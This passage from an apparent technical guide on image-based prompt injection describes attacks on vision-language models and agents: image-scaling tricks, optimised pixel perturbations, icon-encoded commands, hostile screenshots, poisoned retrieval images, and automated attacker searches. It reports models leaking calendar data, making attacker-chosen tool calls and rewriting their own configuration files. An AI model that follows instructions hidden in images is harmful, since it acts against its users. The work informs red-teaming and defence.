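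Trail of Bits' worked example uses bicubic scaling, which computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the 16 pixels around the corresponding point. When the picture shrinks by a factor of four, the standard formula gives the four central pixels of each block a weight of roughly a third each and the other twelve small, mostly negative weights. The attacker therefore has to control about a quarter of the pixels instead of a sixteenth. Trail of Bits calculated which changes to the large picture would produce the small one it wanted, and made those changes in the dark parts of a photo. After shrinking, those parts turned red, and black letters stood out against them.

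The attacker needs to know how the product shrinks pictures, but does not need the model's weights. Common software libraries implement the same method differently, so an image made for one may fail on another. An outsider can identify the method by testing, as Trail of Bits did by sending pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges and examining the distortions that came back. Once the hidden text appears, it is ordinary readable text, and the attack succeeds only if the model follows it.

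The firm reports successful attacks on these products:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, running a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

In the most serious demonstration, a Gemini CLI user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the assistant emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. This worked because the assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the connection's default configuration approved every action without asking the user. Without that setting, the user would have had a chance to stop the email. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even an attentive user would have seen nothing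 wrong there.

Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its results establish that the attack works on real products without showing how reliably. It proposes several fixes:

- **Avoid shrinking.** The product can reject pictures above a certain size. This removes the mismatch altogether, at the cost of turning away large photographs and screenshots.
- **Show the user the picture that the model receives**, including in command-line and programming tools. This only helps if someone looks at the preview.
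- **Require confirmation.** Text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly agrees.
- **Design the whole system to limit the damage from prompt injection.** The firm considers this the strongest defence, because it also covers attacks that don't involve shrinking.

It advises against simply looking for the safest shrinking method, since the attack is not limited to the three common ones. Other processing steps may have similar weaknesses. The abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the idea to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

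### Optimised pixel changes

Some images contain no text at all. The attacker alters the pixels slightly, in a pattern that looks like noise to a person but pushes the model towards a chosen output. Finding the pattern is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(p,\,x+\delta),\ y^{*}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is the original image, *δ* the change to its pixels, *p* the user's text, *f* the model and *y\** the output the attacker wants. The loss, written as a script L, is small when the model gives *y\** a high probability:

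$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\log P\big(y^{*}_{i}\mid y^{*}_{<i},\ p,\ x+\delta\big)$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the target output, each predicted from those before it. The bound *ε* limits how much any colour value may change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16/255 allows each to change by at most 16 steps. A smaller bound makes the change harder to see but leaves the attacker fewer possible changes to choose from.

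The attacker uses the model's weights to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the loss, then adjusts the image accordingly in many small steps. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

Images suit this method better than text does. An attacker using text has to choose from a fixed list of tokens, and odd combinations are easy to detect, but an attacker using an image can change pixel values by tiny amounts. The model also converts images into the same kind of vectors it uses for words, so the attacker can produce vectors that correspond to no written sentence. Researchers call vectors tuned this way a soft prompt.

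Several groups applied the method to vision-language models in 2023. Nagaraja and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* as evidence that such changes weaken a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues optimised images to make a model more likely to produce a fixed set of harmful sentences, which turned the images into jailbreaks. In both cases, the main concern was a user who wants forbidden output.

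Zhang and colleagues describe two other groups that steered models in ways that could serve prompt injection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a model output a fixed sentence containing an instruction, which the user could see in the first reply. The model then followed the instruction because its earlier output was part of its input. Bailey and colleagues either forced a fixed output or trained the image so that the model responded as if it had received a particular written prompt. A fixed output can expose an attack on an unsuspecting user, who will probably notice if they ask about the weather in a photo and receive an unrelated sentence.

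Zhang and colleagues removed this drawback with images that still let the model answer the user's questions but influence how it answers. For each of 15 pictures, they had ChatGPT generate 100 questions with answers that had the desired slant, such as a positive tone or an advertisement. They optimised the image on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the attacker did not need to know what the user would ask.

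On the three open models tested, the images got an advertisement for a cryptocurrency scheme into 33% to 51% of answers, compared with 1% to 36% when the request was made in plain text. The images got a web address of the attacker's choice into 22% to 31% of answers. ChatGPT rated about 96% of the answers as relevant to the question and the picture, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. Some goals were much harder to achieve. For example, an image meant to make InstructBLIP sound negative produced negative answers less often than the unaltered picture did.

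The researchers allowed each colour value to change by up to 32 steps. Halving that limit reduced MiniGPT-4's share of positive answers from 44% to 26%, compared with 18% without an attack. Each image took between one and three and a half hours to make on one or two graphics cards, so an attacker with modest equipment could make one.

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published CrossMPI, which tries to make the model carry out a different task from the one the user typed. It adds two terms to the loss:

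$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the target output. The second compares the model's internal state with the state that the attacker's question and picture would produce. The third penalises fine-grained noise, which people notice and which tends to work on only one model. The weights *α* and *β* set the balance between the terms. CrossMPI also allows larger changes near the main object than in the background, while keeping the average limit at 16 steps.

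The method uses the middle layers of the network, where information from the image and the text combines. The paper presents this choice as important, but its own comparison shows a small effect. On one target, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time using middle layers, 89.2% using early layers and 87.3% using final layers.

CrossMPI assumes that the attacker knows the user's exact question and the original picture. This is plausible for a product that sends the same question with every image, but much less so for an open conversation. The attacks tested also had modest goals. A successful attack made the model name a sheep, a cat or a phone, as if the user had asked which animal or object was in the picture. None of the tests required the model to call a tool or reveal private data.

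Optimised changes are fragile, though an attacker can adapt them to a defence. In the MiniGPT-4 experiment, saving the picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, cut the rate of positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for unaltered pictures. Zhang and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, one revised in response to the defence, which concentrated the changes in a patch. This raised the rate under JPEG compression to 52%, but the changes were no longer concealed because the patch was visible.

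### Why these images often fail on other models

An attacker usually has no access to the weights of a commercial model, but can instead optimise an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one, which researchers call transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models, looking for images that would make a model answer a wide range of harmful requests.

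Every image the researchers optimised worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps. None worked on a clearly different model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. They then optimised images on eight models at once, which took about as many steps as attacking one. Each of these images worked on all eight models but on none outside the group.

The attack transferred only between near-copies of a model. Four models had started from identical parts, and three of them had trained on additional data. An image made for the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made after one pass through the training data produced a score of 87.5% on that version of the model, but only about 40% on the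 version after three passes, which scored about 30% without an attack.

These results suggest that the altered pixels exploit the way one particular network turns a picture into vectors and responds to them. Another network can describe the same pictures equally well with different internal responses, and the pattern then has no particular effect on it. A written instruction transfers more easily, perhaps because every model that reads it extracts the same words. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not fully understand the difference, and they do not claim that transfer is impossible. When they optimised images on eight near-copies of a target, most of the images worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack.

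Later studies report more transfer, though for easier goals. Zhang and colleagues made attack images on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tried them on other models. The share of positive answers from LLaVA rose from 13% without the attack to 47% with it. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, the share fell from 28% to 23%.

CrossMPI's average success rate was 66% on models other than the one used for optimisation. It was about 75% on the five older target models but only about 21% on Qwen2.5-VL. Yang and colleagues got that 21% by optimising images on Qwen2-VL, the direct predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL. On one set of pictures, images optimised on less similar models succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL in 9% to 11% of cases, compared with 21% for images optimised on Qwen2-VL.

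Both studies also report best-case results. Zhang and colleagues tried ten versions of each image on the target and kept the best, while Yang and colleagues report results from the best source model for each target. A real attacker could make these choices only after testing on the target.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on its goal. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would unlock many different harmful requests, which is harder than changing the tone of an answer or producing one simple answer to a known question. Ding and colleagues report success against closed commercial models, but they combined pixel changes with faint text. Their attack may therefore have relied partly on the target models' shared ability to read.

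None of this gives much protection to a product built on openly released weights, because the attacker can optimise an image directly against the model. Even if the company has trained the open model further, an image made for the original may still partly work.

### Meaning carried by symbols

A filter that searches pictures for written instructions will miss an instruction expressed in drawings. NVIDIA showed models a row of icons depicting a printer, a waving person and a globe, and one model wrote a program that prints "hello world". Other rows of icons stood for commands to read a file and to delete one.

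An attacker only needs to supply the picture. A person looking at it would see a few icons that seem harmless, if slightly odd. NVIDIA links the weakness to models such as Llama 4 that process pictures and text together from the first layer, and to training that rewards models for solving visual puzzles. If NVIDIA is right, a model that is better at these puzzles is also more exposed to this attack.

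The evidence is thin because NVIDIA presents individual demonstrations without success rates and does not say what request accompanied each picture. If the user had asked the model to work out what the icons meant, writing the program was a reasonable answer. The demonstrations show that a model can turn pictures into commands, which the attack requires, but not how often a model would do so against the user's wishes. NVIDIA recommends checking the model's actions, such as deleting a file, before it takes them, because a check of the picture's text would find nothing.

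### Agents that work from screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by taking a screenshot, deciding where to click or what to type, and then taking another screenshot. A photo assistant can ignore instructions in a picture and remain nearly as useful, but a screen-reading agent has to act on the words in its screenshots because they include buttons, menus and error messages. One screenshot can also contain an operating system dialogue box next to an advertisement written by a stranger, and the image does not record who controls which part.

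Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, describe earlier attacks of this kind. In a 2024 study, pop-up windows induced agents to click on them, but high success depended on the attacker knowing details of the agent's interface. The study counted only clicks, not their consequences. WebInject, from 2025, changes the pixels of a web page as the browser displays it, with the changes optimised to make the agent take one action chosen by the attacker. Aichberger and colleagues' *Attacking multimodal OS agents with malicious image patches* (2025) also uses adversarial images, confined to part of the screen. Attacks like these face the transfer problem described above, and the further difficulty that the attacker cannot control what else is on the screen.

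VPI-Bench instead uses plain text that anyone watching the screen could read. It assumes that the user has delegated the task and is not watching. Its 306 test cases place instructions in pop-ups on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in messages on imitations of a messaging service and an email client. An AI system that follows them might upload a private file, delete something or write to a third party. About 72% of the cases require access to the user's computer, and the rest require only a browser.

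The benchmark runs each attack to the end and records separately whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. Three language models judge each run by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions. The table shows the share of test cases in which selected agents completed the malicious task, averaged over three runs.

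| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messaging | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, full computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, full computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

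The browser-only figures do not isolate the effect of image input, because those agents could also read the planted text in the page's underlying code. Some attacks may therefore have reached them as ordinary text. The full-computer agents worked from screenshots, so their results are better evidence about images.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 32% of the Amazon attacks in the computer-use harness and all of them in the browser-only harness. Cao and colleagues credit the lower rate to the defences that Anthropic built into its computer-use system. That may be right, but the two harnesses also received different test cases and different views of the page, and on the messaging service the browser-only version resisted attacks better. A model's results in one harness therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, though this comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

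Among the full-computer agents, the newer Sonnet 3.7 did worse than Sonnet 3.5 on the three websites. On Booking.com, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack and declined in 64% of cases, while Sonnet 3.7 did so in 17%. Both models were much easier to mislead through messages and emails than through a pop-up on a news site, where an instruction to handle files looks out of place.

An experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro tested this idea more directly. The agent attempted the planted task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked just for a summary. The planted tasks involved composing and sending something, which fits with replying. A red team that tested the agent only on summaries would have concluded that it was fairly safe.

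These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The 720 failed attempts on newer Claude models in Claude Code suggest that resistance has improved, but they do not show how those models handle hostile screenshots.

### Images planted in a searchable store

Retrieval systems commonly convert each stored picture and the user's question into vectors in the same way, then pass the model the stored items whose vectors are most similar to the question's. If outsiders can add to the collection, for instance by uploading product photos, one planted picture can reach every user whose question retrieves it. The picture has no effect unless a search retrieves it.

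An attack therefore has to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both steps together. They automatically generated believable pictures containing false information and planted them in collections of 30,000 entries, without changing captions or other accompanying text. They had no access to the target system's weights, but obtained the false answer they wanted in 40% to 65% of cases, depending on the configuration. They tested two retrieval designs, four models for creating the vectors and six for writing the answers. Average success stayed above 60% even with models that could give the correct answer from their own knowledge when no picture contradicted it.

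These pictures contain no instructions, so the attack falls outside prompt injection as usually defined. The model does what the user asked but relies on false evidence. A person sees a plausible picture, and a filter that looks for commands finds none. Detecting the attack requires checking where the picture came from or whether its content is true.

An attacker can also use images to copy the collection that a system searches. *Walking the Embedding Space* studies systems that return pictures as answers, such as an assistant that finds comparable medical scans. The attacker is a user who sends pictures containing a written instruction to reproduce whatever the search has found. Each new picture blends one of the attacker's own with one already extracted, which moves the search towards parts of the collection it has not yet reached. With 2,500 queries, the attack recovered up to 611 different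 radiology images. Adjusting the queries this way recovered up to 5.6 times as many items as sending them unadjusted.

The paper also suggests that an attacker could plant such a picture in a shared collection and let an innocent user trigger the instruction, but it does not test this. The attacker would no longer see the results, and so could not adjust the next query. The copied picture would go to the user who asked, so the attacker would still need a way to receive it.

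## Testing the system with and without the capability

If a hostile picture makes the mail assistant forward a payroll file, the red team has found a weakness, but it doesn't yet know how much image input contributed. The same instruction typed into a message might have worked as well. To measure what the capability adds, the team can attack the system with image input turned off, attack it again with image input turned on, and compare the results.

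### Setting up the comparison

The two versions should differ only in the channel. Both need the same model, system prompt, tools, permissions and user tasks. For the mail assistant, the harness could discard attached pictures in the closed version. Using an older text-only model would change both the model and the channel. If the product team wants a new model along with image input, the red team needs four versions, so that each model is tested with and without pictures.

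The attacker's goals stay the same too. It helps to define each goal as an event a program can check, such as a message sent to a particular outside address with a particular file attached. A goal like "the assistant behaves unsafely" depends too much on the judgment of whoever reads the transcript.

Attacker effort is harder to keep equal. A real attacker could use typed text, pictures or both, so the version that accepts images should allow any of these within a single query budget. If the team allows 500 text queries and then adds 500 for pictures, the success rate may rise only because the attacker had twice as many tries. The budget should cover simple manual attempts as well as automated ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as methods that calculate an attack from a model's weights, and sometimes better.

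Comparing the closed and open versions measures the total effect of granting the request. Extra runs help to explain that effect:

| Run | Attacker's text | Attacker's picture | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best text attack | None, channel closed | The risk before the change |
| 2 | Best text attack | A harmless picture | Whether a picture's presence weakens resistance to text |
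| 3 | A harmless message | Best image attack | What a picture can do alone |
| 4 | Free choice | Free choice | The risk after the change |
| 5 | The words from run 3's picture, typed | None, channel closed | Whether the words work without the picture |

If the attack succeeds equally often in runs 3 and 5, the planted words are the problem, and the picture is just another way to deliver them. If it succeeds much more often in run 3, the system is worse at resisting those words when they appear in an image. The team also needs a run with no attack, because an assistant may sometimes send the wrong file on its own.

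Using the same goals in both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the attacker achieves 12 of 100 goals with the channel closed and 20 with it open. If these were two unrelated sets of 100 goals, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. With matched goals, the team can set aside every goal that came out the same way both times. Perhaps nine goals succeeded only with the channel open and one only with it closed. If the channel made no difference, each of these ten would be equally likely to fall either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven is

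$$2\times\frac{\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}}\approx 2\%$$

The same 8-point difference is now fairly strong evidence that the channel matters.

### How many tries are enough

A test with no successful attacks can still leave considerable risk. Suppose each try has the same probability *p* of success and the tries are independent. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with 100 failures is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

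$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 3\%$$

For larger numbers of tries, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed tries in a row.

An attacker who can keep trying benefits from even a low rate. If each try has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%$$

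At a rate of 3%, which 100 clean tests can't rule out, it would be 95%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Ten attempts on one scenario share the same user request, tools and hiding place for the instruction, so they provide less information than ten attempts on ten scenarios. In the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, testers made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios without success. Counting attempts puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. Counting scenarios puts it at about 4%, which is the safer figure for judging how many similar scenarios might be vulnerable. Neither limit covers kinds of scenarios or attacks that the testers didn't try.

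An average success rate can also hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success per try in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest. Its average rate is 1%. After 100 tries in each scenario, it will have succeeded at least once in about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every scenario had a 1% rate. More tries would bring the 43% closer to 50% but never above it.

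Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card, the developer's account of its tests, that a single attack on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would almost always include a success. The observed success rate was only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so the setting mattered at least as much as the number of tries.

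A red team should therefore report both the success rate per try and the share of goals achieved within the whole budget. It should also send each successful input several more times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

### A persistent attack on current models

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026) applied this kind of sustained effort to images. In its black-box attack, the attacker controls only a single picture and cannot change the user's specific question about it, the system prompt, the tools or the conversation. For the attack to succeed, the model must also carry out a harmful action exactly, because a tool call with one misspelled argument may fail to run.

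The researchers took 100 scanned documents, each with a question about its contents, and gave the attacker two kinds of goal:

- **Private data.** The system prompt contained an invented person's profile and told the model to keep it secret. The attack succeeded if the reply contained one particular item, such as a health condition. There were ten profiles with ten items each.
- **Tool calls.** The model had a tool that it was supposed to use only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack succeeded if the model called that tool with exactly the arguments the attacker had chosen. Describing the call, or writing program code for it, did not count.

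The attack adds a single line of text to the picture, specifying the output the attacker wants. The model can produce that output and still answer the user's question, whereas most earlier attacks tried to get the model to drop the user's task for another.

An automated search then improves the wording. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 32 versions, the software puts each into the picture, and the target model responds. A second instance of Claude Opus 4.6 scores the responses from 1 to 10, and the best version becomes the starting point for the next round. The search ends at the first success or after 50 rounds, so each goal uses up to 1,600 queries. A fixed program, not a model, decides whether the attack succeeded.

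The table gives the share of the 100 tasks in which the attack succeeded. "Before search" means a single attempt with the new type of wording.

| Model | Private data, best earlier method | Private data, after search | Tool call, best earlier method | Tool call, before search | Tool call, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 99% | 9% | 6% | 47% |
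| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 99% | 18% | 32% | 85% |

On three open models, the full attack succeeded in 82% to 100% of tasks for either goal.

Three of the earlier methods optimised pixel changes on open models and relied on those changes also working on the target models. Two of the three never succeeded on any of the six targets, although the researchers had built one of these methods from newer open models to improve transfer. The third, CoTTA, by Ding and colleagues, had a success rate of at most 10%. The fourth method wrote ordinary instructions into the picture, following the examples in VPI-Bench, and succeeded 18% of the time on the commercial models. CoTTA, VPI-Bench and one of the other pixel methods had reportedly succeeded on black-box systems in their original tests, but those results did not carry over to newer models and stricter goals.

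The comparison is uneven, however, because only the new attack could query the target 1,600 times. It is fairer to compare the earlier written instructions with the new attack's results before this search. On that basis, the new wording raised the average tool-call rate across all six models from 8.7% to 31.7%. On GPT-5.5 it lowered the rate from 9% to 6%, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. For the two most resistant models, nearly all of the final 47% came from the search.

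Half of the successful searches on Claude Opus 4.7 took at least 17 rounds, or more than 500 queries, so a red team that stopped after 100 queries would have missed most of these weaknesses. The model refused almost every query, but the attacker still succeeded on 47 of the 100 tasks. The published averages imply roughly 115,000 queries across all the tasks and about one success for each of those 47, which is a success rate of about 0.04% per query.

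An attacker doesn't always need to optimise a picture on the target model. Pictures optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 produced the tool call in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers reused successful wording in a different document with a different question, it worked in 30% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask can therefore prepare a picture in advance, though with less success.

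Hiding the text reduced the attack's success much more on some models than on others. Lowering the contrast between the text and its background cut the tool-call rate from 47% to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With very small lettering, the rate was 7% on Claude Opus 4.7, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Placing the text in one particular position reduced the rate on Claude Opus 4.7 to 1%. A red team that tries only one size, contrast and position may therefore conclude that a model is safe when it would fail with another layout.

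The experiment is also limited in how it measures harm. In the private-data test, the secret appeared in the reply, which normally goes to the user, so an outside attacker would still need a way to receive it. The tool-call test comes closer to measuring real damage, but it measured only whether the model issued the call, not the call's effects.

### Text alone and text with an image

Chen and colleagues also ran something close to a paired test. They simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker was a stranger in the channel who could send the agent messages and pictures. OpenClaw's system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in outside content, and the software wraps strangers' messages in warnings.

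Each of the 100 goals was to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files with a sentence that permits something previously forbidden, such as running commands from a certain website. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt at every launch, so one successful attack would make the agent treat a stranger's words as trusted instructions until someone noticed. The agent also had to make the change without posting anything in the channel that might alert a person.

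| Model | Text alone | Text with an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

These differences are far too large to be chance. They are good evidence that this simulated agent was much easier to attack with pictures than with text alone. The researchers then sent one picture and one text message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got it to download and run a malicious script. This single demonstration confirms that the attack can work outside the simulation, but it doesn't show how often.

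It is less clear how much of the increase came from the picture itself, because the text differed too. In the text-only test, the attacker model built up long fake conversations and kept revising them. In the image test, the typed message was a simpler, fixed attack designed to make the agent believe that whatever came next was from its owner, and the search improved only the picture. The study doesn't report results for that fixed message with a harmless picture, or for the attack picture with a harmless message. Of the five runs above, it includes only runs 1 and 4.

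The two attacks may also have had different budgets. The paper gives the text attack 1,600 steps, but elsewhere the limit is 50 steps of 32 queries each, or 1,600 queries. If "steps" means queries in the text attack's budget, the budgets match. Otherwise, the text attack had more tries and still did worse.

The results may also depend on where the harness puts the picture. The tests on commercial models put it in the user's message, following the companies' standard format. The researchers did not test pictures returned by a tool, and they expect the attack to work less well there because models learn to give tool results less authority than users. The tests match the case where a user uploads a picture they found online. A mail assistant that fetches attachments through a tool might resist the attack better than these figures suggest, and its red team should test the picture where the product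 will put it.

### Trying defences against old images

The study also tested seven simple defences with the pictures from the tool-call experiment. Two add a rule to the system prompt. Two degrade the picture to try to make the planted line illegible. In the other three, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, first extracts the text from the picture, and the main model then receives both the text and the picture. The figures are again shares of 100 tasks.

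| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Rule to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Rule to call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
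| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The best defence differed for each model. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but left its success rate at 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rule about tools helped a great deal on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly at all on GPT-5.5, even though it included examples of what an injection might look like. A company that switches models can't assume its old defence will still work. The study doesn't report how well the models answered users' questions under each defence, and blurring a scanned document could easily make it harder for them to read.

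All of these figures probably understate the risk. The search optimised each picture against a model with no defence, and the researchers added the defence only afterwards. An attacker would run the search against the defended product. On GPT-5.5, a first attempt at a tool call succeeded in 6% of tasks and the search raised that to 47%, so the 4% success rate at halved resolution may be a starting point for an attacker. For text attacks, Chen and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every combination of model and defence tested.

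Part of each apparent improvement in the table could also be due to chance. The row with no defence matches the original attack results exactly, so it appears to repeat them instead of reporting a new run. Some pictures may have succeeded partly by luck, since the search stops at the first success in up to 1,600 queries. If the researchers sent those pictures again with no defence, some would probably fail. A red team can check for this by resending the pictures to both the undefended and defended systems.

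A proper test of a defence starts a new search for attacks with the defence in place and the same query budget as the original search. This takes a lot of compute, because each query runs the target and the models that write and score the attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest smaller budgets for teams that can't run 1,600 queries, but the results then support a weaker claim about the defence.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft tested earlier

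Companies compared image input with text input well before agents were common. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (25 September 2023) describes how the company prepared image input for GPT-4. Its testers turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether they would work again as images.

This resembles the comparison of runs 3 and 5, because only the form of the words changes. It can show whether safety training on typed requests also covers words in pictures. It can't find attacks that exist only in images, such as text too faint for people to see.

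OpenAI made a similar check on harmful requests by replacing up to two words in each with pictures, such as a photo of a knife for the word "kill". It also trained the model on examples of this kind, after which the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in the company's tests. When requests that it should refuse were given as screenshots, the model and a separate refusal system together refused 100%, which was the company's target. OpenAI also extracted any text in an uploaded picture and ran it through the moderation system it used for typed text. Finally, it confirmed that the model with vision refused harmful text as reliably as the model without it, a check that a red team could easily forget.

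In all of these tests, the user is the attacker. The card describes no test in which a third party plants an instruction in a picture that an innocent user then uploads. External testers looked for weaknesses specific to images, but OpenAI's example is that the model's advice on which state to move to depended on the order of the flags it saw. Over a thousand early users tried the model for three months before launch, and another 16,000 blind and low-vision people used it through the app Be My Eyes. This trial was unlikely to reveal attacks by third parties, because the users had ordinary questions and OpenAI's review of user traffic covered identifying people, giving medical advice and solving CAPTCHAs.

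Within three weeks, members of the public had demonstrated the missing attack. Willison (2023) collected several examples on 14 October in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. In the simplest, by Meet Patel, a user asked for a description of a picture and the model instead followed the instruction written in it. Riley Goodside used off-white text on a white background, so the picture looked blank to a person. The model replied that it didn't know what the picture said and then advertised a sale.

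The most serious demonstration came from Rehberger. His cartoon of a robot with speech bubbles got the model to send a summary of the conversation to his server through an image URL, the same route as in his attack on Bard. He had reported this route to OpenAI in April 2023, months before image input was widely available, so what the picture added was a new way to get instructions to the model. Filtering pictures for harmful text was unlikely to help, because the cartoon's text contained nothing that such a filter would normally block.

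Daniel Feldman showed how an attack could target an ordinary business. He hid text in a picture of a résumé, and the model recommended hiring the candidate. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* reports that, according to Feldman, the attack didn't always work and depended on exactly where he placed the words. All of these demonstrations are limited to GPT-4V, a model from 2023. They show that it was vulnerable but not how vulnerable, because none came with a success rate.

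Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft compared the two channels more directly when they jailbroke a vision-language model, and found that instructions on a picture worked better than typed ones. They sent the pictures straight to the model's programming interface, whereas OpenAI's 100% result included a separate refusal system. The opposite outcomes could therefore come from that extra layer or from differences between the two models. Microsoft gives no success rates or number of attempts, so it is unknown how much better the pictures worked.

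The case was still useful because it led the team to a specific cause, which they recorded as insufficient safety training for images. Their standard record also lists the actor, here an adversarial user. If OpenAI had listed the actor for each of its 2023 tests, it would have been obvious that none of the actors were third parties.

### What the newest system cards report

A red team can save effort if the model's developer has already measured how well the model resists hostile images. But developers mostly break down prompt injection results by setting, such as coding or browsing, rather than by whether the instruction arrived as text or in an image.

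OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers vision and prompt injection in separate sections. The vision tests combine text and images in requests that the model should refuse, so the user is again the attacker. Astra generally did better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt injection tests cover coding, tool use and computer use together, and the card gives no separate figure for images.

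On 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, the model's average resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Attacks therefore succeeded in about 0.21% of queries, a higher rate than on Claude Opus 4.7, where about 0.04% was enough to reach 47% of the goals. The attacks were different, so these rates can't be used to rank the two models, but a low rate per query doesn't rule out a high rate for an attacker who keeps searching. OpenAI also used the same kind of automated attacker to train Astra, so these tests may overstate its resistance to unfamiliar methods.

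The company has dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. One of them, which covered connections to outside services, was the only injection test that VentureBeat found for GPT-5.5 when it compared developers' safety documents. In *Repeat-After-Me*, GPT-5.5 issued the attacker's tool call in 47% of the tasks. A model can therefore resist the known attacks in a test and still be vulnerable to others.

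Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises the model's injection results as similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every test reported. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's test categories have been fairly stable across models. VentureBeat lists tool use, coding, computer use and browser use for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved most in coding, computer use and browser use.

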